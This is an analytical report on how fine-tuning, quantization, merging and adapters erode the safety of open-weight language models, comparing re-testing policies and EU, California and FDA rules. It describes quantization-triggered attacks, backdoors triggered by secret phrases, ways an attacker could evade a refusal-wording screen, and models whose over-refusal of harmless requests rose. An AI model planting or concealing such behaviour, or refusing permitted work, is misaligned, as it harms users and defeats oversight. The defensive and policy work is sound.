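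| Fine-tune | Purpose | Loss of safety (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained on content-safety data | 14 |
| Llama, Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | 6 |
| Llama, code-instruct | Programming | 3 |
| Llama, Vikhr-Instruct | Following instructions | −6 (safer) |
| Qwen, Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | 13 |
| Qwen, Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | −18 (safer) |

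The eight Llama models lost 4.9 points on average, but this overstates accidental loss because one is the original model before Meta trained it to follow instructions, and someone had deliberately removed the refusals from another. The other six lost 3.3 points on average. The four Qwen models showed no average loss, but their rate of wrongly refusing harmless requests rose by an average of 20 points. The tool-using model in the last row became safer partly by refusing more requests, including harmless ones.

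The samples are small and the grades are noisy. When Han and Takahashi checked their three automated judges on a later set of replies, all three agreed only about 22% of the time. A difference of 2 or 3 points therefore means little, but the two losses of 13 and 14 points deserve attention. Nobody would have predicted them from a description of the model, since the worst Llama fine-tune was trained on a dataset meant for content safety.

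Documentation rarely helps. Han and Takahashi collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small base models and used a language model to check descriptions that mentioned relevant keywords for safety information. Only 147, or 5.5% of the collection, were identified as having any. Even this count uses a generous standard, because it includes any safety-related intent, so a page stating that the model no longer refuses anything could qualify.

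### The number of derivatives

Han and Takahashi also recorded how many derivatives Hugging Face listed for each of these base models on 7 January 2026:

| Base model | Fine-tunes | Adapters | Merges | Quantized copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 845 | 617 | 25 | 230 |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 608 | 173 | 14 | 235 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 362 | 47 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 234 | 10 | 2 | 26 |
| Total | 2,049 | 847 | 51 | 511 |

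That is 3,458 derivatives of four small models. The counts include only public files whose owners named the base model, so they omit private copies. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) used a July 2025 snapshot of the whole site, with about 1.86 million models of all kinds and 3.02 million recorded links between parents and derivatives.

Many derivatives have derivatives of their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 146 models across five generations to one IBM model, whose 18 direct descendants were five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps from the original. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the gap between the model that was evaluated and the one people use widens with each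 generation.

A tester should compare a derivative with the last version that passed a proper safety test, not only with its immediate parent. If a fine-tune loses 14 points of safety and a volunteer's quantized copy of it loses no more, comparing the copy only with the fine-tune would miss the loss. The tester should also check that the derivative's failure rate is acceptable in its own right. Otherwise, five successive changes that each lower safety by 3 points could all pass.

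### Accidents and attacks in the same stage

There is a case for including accidental safety losses in the proposed stage because, like the attacks in it, they depend on a modification made after the last evaluation. Whoever approves a compressed model usually can't tell before testing whether somebody sabotaged it, and needs to test it either way. A rule that required new tests only where an attack seemed likely would miss Kadadekar's copies.

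But putting accidents in a stage of attacks would make the records misleading. If a security team logged every over-compressed Llama model as an attack, most of the attacks in its figures would be mistakes by well-meaning volunteers. The remedies also differ. After an accident, the sensible response may be to use 8 bits instead of 4, while after an attack the team should stop using that publisher's files and warn others. Tse and colleagues separate the two by listing the loss of safety through harmless fine-tuning as an accident risk.

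It would be clearer to record the risk stage and the attack stage separately. The risk stage is the step that makes the safety test result wrong, whatever the cause. The attack stage applies only if somebody deliberately arranged this. A bad GPTQ copy of a model nobody had tampered with would have "modification after the last evaluation" as its risk stage and no attack stage. A model that an attacker prepared to fail when quantized would have that entry in both fields. Classing by timing would then cover accidents as well as attacks, without labelling accidents as attacks.

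Measurements alone often can't show whether a safety failure was sabotage or an accident. A rise of 60 or 70 points in harmful behaviour after a modification doesn't prove sabotage, because Llama 3.2 1B lost that much of its refusal behaviour with no attacker involved. It also isn't proof if adding random noise to the weights makes the problem disappear, because ordinary changes in behaviour can also depend on the exact rounding errors. An investigator should quantize a trusted model from the same family with the same software and see whether it fails similarly. An attacker could exploit this uncertainty by choosing a method known to damage refusals, so that victims blame the compression.

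### Screening by the wording of refusals

Kadadekar proposed a quick way to decide which compressed copies need a full safety test. Models trained to refuse tend to use the same few openings, such as "I cannot help with that". In the copies that lost their safety behaviour, the remaining refusals became longer and more varied. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) measures this change with four features: the share of refusals that use the most common opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings, and the average length of a refusal.

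For each feature, the tester takes the size of the change from the baseline and rescales it to a value φ between 0 and 1. The index is a weighted sum:

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Features that were more closely correlated with the loss of refusals in Kadadekar's data have a larger weight w. Scores below 0.10 count as low risk and scores of 0.40 or more as high. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.43. The share of its most common opening had fallen by 33.5 points, and its refusals were 68 tokens (pieces of words) longer on average.

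The index flagged 22 of the 45 copies, including all ten problem cases, and put the other 23 in the low-risk group. With only ten cases, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 72%. Kadadekar chose the features and cutoffs using the same 45 copies. Refitting the weights with each copy left out in turn gave the same result, but this didn't test the choice of features. Using only the number of different openings identified nine of the ten problem cases.

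Kadadekar says the index can select copies for testing but does not certify that the rest are safe. It needs recalibrating for other software, another judge, models with 13 billion weights or more, multi-turn conversations, and languages other than English. Recalibrating for language matters because *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) found that quantization reduced safety most outside English.

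The index can also indicate low risk only because a model has no refusals to measure. Kadadekar tried it on published replies from two unrelated models, one of which had refused 79 of 100 jailbreak requests and the other none. The score was 0.0, nominally low risk. Kadadekar treats this as insufficient data, and the index isn't meant for comparing unrelated models. But a quantization attack could also leave a model with almost no refusals, so any software that uses the index should count refusals first.

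### Three policies for re-testing

A company or hosting site could test every derivative, only those made by listed kinds of change, or only those that a quick screening test flags. Kadadekar's 45 copies allow a rough comparison of these options. The second row uses a list that fits this data well, and the third row uses one that leaves out quantization.

| Policy | Full tests | Problem cases found | What an attacker could do |
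|---|---|---|---|
| Test every copy | 45 | 10 of 10 | Plant behaviour that the test doesn't cover |
| Test AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF below 4 bits | 23 | 10 of 10 | Target a format that is exempt |
| Test only merges and fine-tunes | 0 | 0 of 10 | Use any quantization attack |
| Screen with RTSI, then test flagged copies | 22 | 10 of 10 | Leave the wording of refusals alone |

Testing everything finds all ten by definition, because the full test identified them. The safety runs and the main grading took about 50 hours of computing for 51 versions, or roughly an hour each. At the $0.77 an hour that Kadadekar paid to rent a processor for the larger models, a test costs about 75 cents, and testing all 3,458 derivatives of the four small models would cost around $2,600. Much larger models would cost more, and this price excludes the time spent writing prompts and interpreting results. It would still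 be feasible to test each file that somebody publishes or uses, though not every possible merge.

A full test still misses behavior it doesn't measure, such as planted advertising or a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. The other two policies have the same weakness because they run the same test, only less often.

A list of changes is easy to explain and needs no measurements. On this data, the list did as well as the screen and required only one more full test. But both benefited from hindsight, and the list is much easier to exploit. It exempts 8-bit and 4-bit GGUF copies because ordinary models usually stay safe in those formats, yet the GGUF attack from ETH Zurich worked on 4-bit files of this kind. A format's safety with ordinary models is weak evidence that it is safe for models from an untrusted publisher.

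A list of weight changes would also miss cache compression. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* reports that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when its cache was compressed, while a standard measure of text prediction worsened by only 3%. The paper's audit takes 35 minutes, which again suggests that lack of computing power isn't the main obstacle to re-testing.

The screen saves less than it first appears to because it needs replies to harmful requests from every copy. If it uses 100 of the 468 safety prompts and the tester reuses those replies, screening all 45 copies and fully testing 22 takes about 12,600 replies instead of 21,060. This saves 40%, or roughly $14 of the $34 that 45 full tests would cost. The screen could also miss an attacker who plants advertisements or targets one narrow subject, because the attack might leave the wording of refusals unchanged and so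 never trigger the full test.

A full test is therefore the best choice for a company about to rely on a particular model, and skipping it to save a dollar makes little sense. A screen is more useful to a hosting site with thousands of new uploads a day, which could use the scores to decide what to test first. A list of changes could serve as a reminder that a new test is due, as long as nobody assumes a change is safe because it isn't listed.

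### Safety Cards that derivatives must renew

Hugging Face models normally come with a model card, a page that describes the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the site's 500 most-downloaded models. All but two had a card, and 75% of the models had some safety-related content, compared with 5.5% for small derivatives. The figure is much higher partly because these are the most popular models and partly because the keyword search was very broad. It included words that are common in technical writing, such as "environment", "capabilities" and "availability".

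Chae and colleagues propose a separate Safety Card. It would record which models and data influenced the new model, how its developers trained it to be safe, how it behaved when people tried to misuse it, and what nobody had tested. The card would apply "only to this specific release and checkpoint" (a checkpoint is one saved set of weights). Anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model "must update or replace" the card with new evaluations. This requirement is close to the timing criterion, because an old result stops counting when the model changes.

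The details are weaker than that rule. The template lists distillation (training a model on another's outputs), added synthetic data, merging and retraining for alignment as changes that require a new safety evaluation, but not quantization. A volunteer who uploads a compressed copy seems to need a new card because they are redistributing the model, but a company that compresses its own download is not redistributing it. After fine-tuning, the template requires only a spot check of important scenarios, and numerical benchmarks are optional. The section that identifies the model has no fields for its precision or the file's fingerprint, so a reader might not know which version the tester ran. Adding quantization to the list and those two fields to the form would fix much of this.

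Under the proposal, whoever makes the derivative would run the new tests and, in practice, pay for them. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, agree that the developer who fine-tuned the model is usually best placed to measure the damage. That developer has the original model, the new one and the training data. For a small model, the computing costs less than a cup of coffee, but a volunteer who publishes twelve versions of a 31-billion-weight model would pay more and has no customers to cover the expense.

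The proposal is also voluntary. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites could reward good cards with badges and more prominent listings, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. They accept that developers have reasons to report selectively, and recommend outside audits and checks by the hosting site. Those checks matter most for attacks, because a malicious publisher can fill in a Safety Card as well as anyone else. Even if the full-precision model has an accurate card, a company that quantizes the model would have to pay for its own test, unless the law or a contract requires someone else to pay.

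## When the law requires a modified model to be assessed again

Some laws in the EU and the US already require companies to reassess a product they change after approval. Whether these laws cover a quantized, merged or adapted model depends on what people use the model for and who changes it. One EU rule also depends on how much computing the change took.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

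The EU AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or acts as a safety component in a medical device. A provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling such a system or putting it into service. The assessment checks whether the system meets requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

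Point 23 of the Act's *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after a system goes on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Under paragraph 4 of *Article 43* (European Commission), a substantially modified system must go through a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will keep running it.

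The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment left both of these provisions unchanged but postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt until somebody significantly changes their design.

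The definition is close to the timing criterion because it compares the present system with the one the provider assessed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to screen job applications. Suppose the vendor compresses the software's model after the assessment, which it had not planned to do, and the software becomes less accurate for older applicants. That would probably be a substantial modification. Merging in another model or adding an adapter would also count if it had the same effect. It would not matter whether an attacker planted the fault or the compression caused it by accident.

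The vendor must carry out the new assessment if it makes the change. If the retailer makes the change, it becomes the provider under the European Commission's *Article 25* and takes over the duty. Since the July amendment, the Act has specified what help the original provider owes the new one, including, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Original providers that refuse to help can face fines.

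For recruitment and most other listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. A retailer that didn't realise quantization could change a model's decisions might therefore reassess its software using the old full-precision results. The law would have required a new assessment, but it wouldn't have guaranteed that the quantized model was tested.

### Planned changes and uncertain effects

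The legal definition differs from the timing criterion when a provider plans a change in advance. The timing criterion includes the QHijack attack even though the company always intended to quantize the base model after the safety test. Under the Act, quantization that the provider foresaw in its conformity assessment is not a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

This is sensible if the provider tested the compressed version during the original assessment. If the provider only mentioned that it might compress the model later, nobody has checked the version that will run. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, which determines how much reassessment others must do later. Providers therefore have an incentive to list as many future changes as they can. Regulators could limit this by accepting a planned change only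 if the provider had tested the resulting model or committed to a specific test before using it.

A separate provision covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider planned in advance don't count as substantial modifications if the technical documentation describes them and explains how the system will stay compliant. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

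The definition also creates a problem for unplanned changes, because a provider usually has to test a quantized model to find out whether quantization affected compliance and therefore whether the model needs a new assessment. Checking only the model's general quality could give the wrong answer, as it would have for several of Kadadekar's compressed models.

The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, has a lower threshold. It calls for a new assessment after a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Under that wording, almost any quantization of a high-risk system's model would require a new assessment, since a provider can rarely rule out an effect in advance. But recitals only help courts interpret the binding articles, and the binding definition refers to changes that do affect compliance.

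When CERRE published its analysis in June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests that the guidelines list technical changes that may affect compliance. Its own list includes fine-tuning, distillation and unlearning, but not quantization or merging. It also recommends learning from draft guidance on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, where a criterion for software updates is whether they make new attacks possible. That criterion suits quantization well, given the ETH Zurich attacks.

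### Systems, purposes and combinations

The Act's high-risk rules apply to AI systems, meaning the whole product and its purpose, while the timing criterion applies to the weights. A company can therefore take on legal duties without changing any weights. In another of CERRE's examples, a company connects a general-purpose chat system to a tool that filters job applicants and becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the chat system a new purpose.

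A company can also change a model's weights without having to have it assessed again. Filtering messages on a games forum isn't one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, so the forum could quantize its moderation model without a conformity assessment before or after. Its users might still see much more prohibited content afterwards. CERRE notes that general-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment, which makes it hard to apply a rule about departures from that baseline.

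Assessing each system separately can also miss problems that arise between them. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates patients' surgical risk and two others use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and the other to set alarm thresholds. Under a plan declared in advance, the supplier updates the risk model, which makes its estimates more accurate for elderly patients but gives the other two systems a different range of scores from the one their makers tested. Nobody has modified those two systems, and the planned update probably isn't a substantial modification, yet the alarms may become less reliable. Merged models and pairs of adapters can fail in a similar way.

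Several small updates could also add up to a large change without any one of them requiring a new assessment. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks of the accumulated effect, and acknowledges that these would add to providers' costs. As with derivatives of derivatives, the updated model should be compared with the last fully assessed version.

### The one-third threshold for general-purpose models

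The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as Llama and Gemma, but it does not settle who must comply when somebody modifies one, as the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The Commission answered this in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a modifier becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The guidelines treat a modification as significant if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

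A common estimate of training computation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 comes from counting operations for each weight and token: about two to produce an output and four to work out how the weights should change. For a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

C = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

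A third of that, the threshold, is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is 50,000 times less than the threshold. To reach it, the modifier would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens.

| Change to the 8-billion-weight model | Approximate operations | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all weights on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 50,000 times |
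| Train an adapter on the same text | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 75,000 times |
| Take one training step on 32 examples of 500 tokens | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 300 million times |
| Merge two fine-tuned versions | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ | 5 trillion times |
| Round every weight once | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | 10 trillion times |

The adapter figure is lower because the trainer doesn't calculate changes to the frozen base weights. The last two rows count a few arithmetic operations per weight and involve no training. Some quantization methods also run sample text through the model, but the compute this takes is also far below the threshold. Counting the fine-tuning that produced the two merged models would raise the merge's total to about 10¹⁹ operations, still a tiny fraction of the one-third threshold.

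If a modifier does not know how much computing the original developer used, the guidelines provide fixed thresholds. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². The fine-tuning example would still be roughly 7,000 times too small.

The amount of computing a modification uses is a poor guide to how much it affects safety. The single training step in the table resembles the one that made Bakman and colleagues' fragile models unsafe, and rounding, the change that needs the least computing, activates the ETH Zurich attacks. A threshold based on computing makes more sense for new capabilities, since building a much more capable model usually takes a lot of training, but it can still miss a small fine-tune that restores abilities the developer had suppressed.

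The threshold applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider produces another version of the same model, however much computing it uses. If Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemma further, it would keep its existing duties for Gemma. A volunteer who compressed Gemma would almost certainly have no provider duties under these guidelines.

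Crossing the threshold wouldn't necessarily lead to a new safety test either. Providers of ordinary general-purpose models mainly have to supply documentation, follow copyright rules and summarise their training data. The Act requires safety evaluations, including adversarial testing, only for models with systemic risk. Orrick also notes that a modifier's duties cover only the modification. This limit keeps the paperwork manageable, but a safety test would still have to cover the whole modified model.

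### California's rule for frontier models

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers of very large models. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10²⁶ training operations, counting later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The 8-billion-weight model in the example used about 1/140 as many.

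A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The report must be public by the time of deployment (DLA Piper, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons.

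SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough for a new report. One developer could count a 4-bit version of its model as substantially modified and another might not. Outsiders can compare the published criteria, but SB 53 sets no common minimum.

Somebody who downloads a frontier model and quantizes it, merges it with another model or trains a small adapter for it doesn't become a frontier developer, because SB 53 covers only those who use the required amount of computing themselves. In most of the attacks described so far, neither the users nor the attackers would have duties under SB 53.

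Another California law has a lower threshold but imposes a lighter duty. The California Legislature's *SB 53* summarises it as requiring developers to publish documentation about their training data before they make a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The law covers updates that materially change a system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. A developer who published a fine-tuned model could therefore have to publish a description of its training data without having to test the model's safety.

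### Change plans that the FDA approves in advance

A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has expressly allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with the original device. The plan covers changes the manufacturer can predict, and the manufacturer can make them without a new submission as long as it follows the plan.

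The FDA's 2024 guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that the manufacturer describe the specific changes it intends to make, set out how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The testing plan includes acceptance criteria, which the manufacturer writes before seeing the results.

The manufacturer of a device that reads clinic notes and flags urgent cases might plan to compress its model from 16 bits to 4, using a named method. The plan could require the manufacturer to run both versions on 1,000 labelled notes, including 200 urgent ones, and reject the compressed version if it misses more than two urgent cases that the original caught. The plan would permit the manufacturer to release the compressed version without returning to the FDA only if it passes this test.

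This approach solves the main problem with planned changes under the EU definition, because the plan includes a test of the modified device. It resembles the paired audit that Li and colleagues proposed for adapters, and it too can miss harm that the test questions don't cover.

Quantization fits such a plan well, because the manufacturer can name the method, the settings and the software. An adapter can also fit if the manufacturer specifies its purpose, the kind of data and the training procedure. It would be very difficult to describe a merge in enough detail if the other model doesn't exist yet. A plan also covers only the manufacturer's own changes, so the developer of an open model couldn't use one to approve changes its users might make.

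| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Would quantization, merging or an adapter trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems, from December 2027 | The provider, or whoever modifies the system and so becomes its provider | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Yes, if it has either effect |
| EU general-purpose models | A downstream modifier | A significant change, which the guidelines take to mean more than a third of the original training computation | Quantization and merging no; an adapter almost never |
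| California's SB 53 | A frontier developer | Deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Possibly, if the developer makes the change; no, if a user does |
| FDA device rules | The device manufacturer | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | Often, unless an authorised plan covers it |

A company outside medicine could write a similar plan. It might approve two compression methods and a short list of adapters, set the test questions and pass marks in advance, and require a special decision for anything else. Engineers would then know which test to run before each change, and couldn't relax the standard after a disappointing result.

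### The case for high thresholds

The Commission deliberately chose a high threshold. It says in its *General FAQ* that people who modify a general-purpose model should become providers only in exceptional circumstances. In The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a Commission spokesperson said that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all the obligations.

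This argument is strong when applied to volunteers and small companies. Safety-testing a small model is cheap, but legal compliance involves much more than a test. If documentation took only ten hours per model, the makers of the 3,458 derivatives that Han and Takahashi counted would spend about 17 working years in total. Many volunteers would stop publishing compressed models. Users would then have to compress the models themselves, probably with less skill and no public record of how they did it.

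A computing threshold is also predictable, because an engineer can work out in advance whether a training run will exceed a third of the original model's training compute, given a reasonable estimate of that compute. A rule based on effects requires testing and judgement, and lawyers may disagree about the result. CERRE adds that defining substantial modification too broadly could discourage companies from improving their systems. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, which would benefit from lighter duties, were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series containing this analysis. The concern is still reasonable, since a company might also delay a security fix to avoid a new assessment.

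These arguments justify limiting who takes on all of a provider's duties, but they don't show that small modifications are safe enough to skip testing. Lawmakers could keep the high threshold for documentation and copyright duties and set a much lower one for a short safety test. California already applies different duties to different developers, requiring catastrophic-risk summaries from the largest and training-data documentation from many others.

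Companies can also reduce costs by reusing old test results. CERRE notes that under the Blue Guide, the EU's general guidance on product rules, a company reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests for aspects that the modification didn't affect. For example, a company that changes only the colour of a medical device's screen can keep its old accuracy results. This saves less after quantization, because rounding alters weights throughout the model and the company can't easily tell which behaviours are unchanged. A reasonable compromise would be to test every important behaviour briefly and run longer tests where the results have changed.

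This lighter duty would make most sense for organisations that use modified models to make decisions about other people or provide services to them. They are best placed to test what they run, and they usually have more money than the volunteers who supply the files. A hospital or employer also has its own reasons to find a fault, unlike a malicious publisher. Smaller organisations could rely on someone else's signed test results for the same files and settings.
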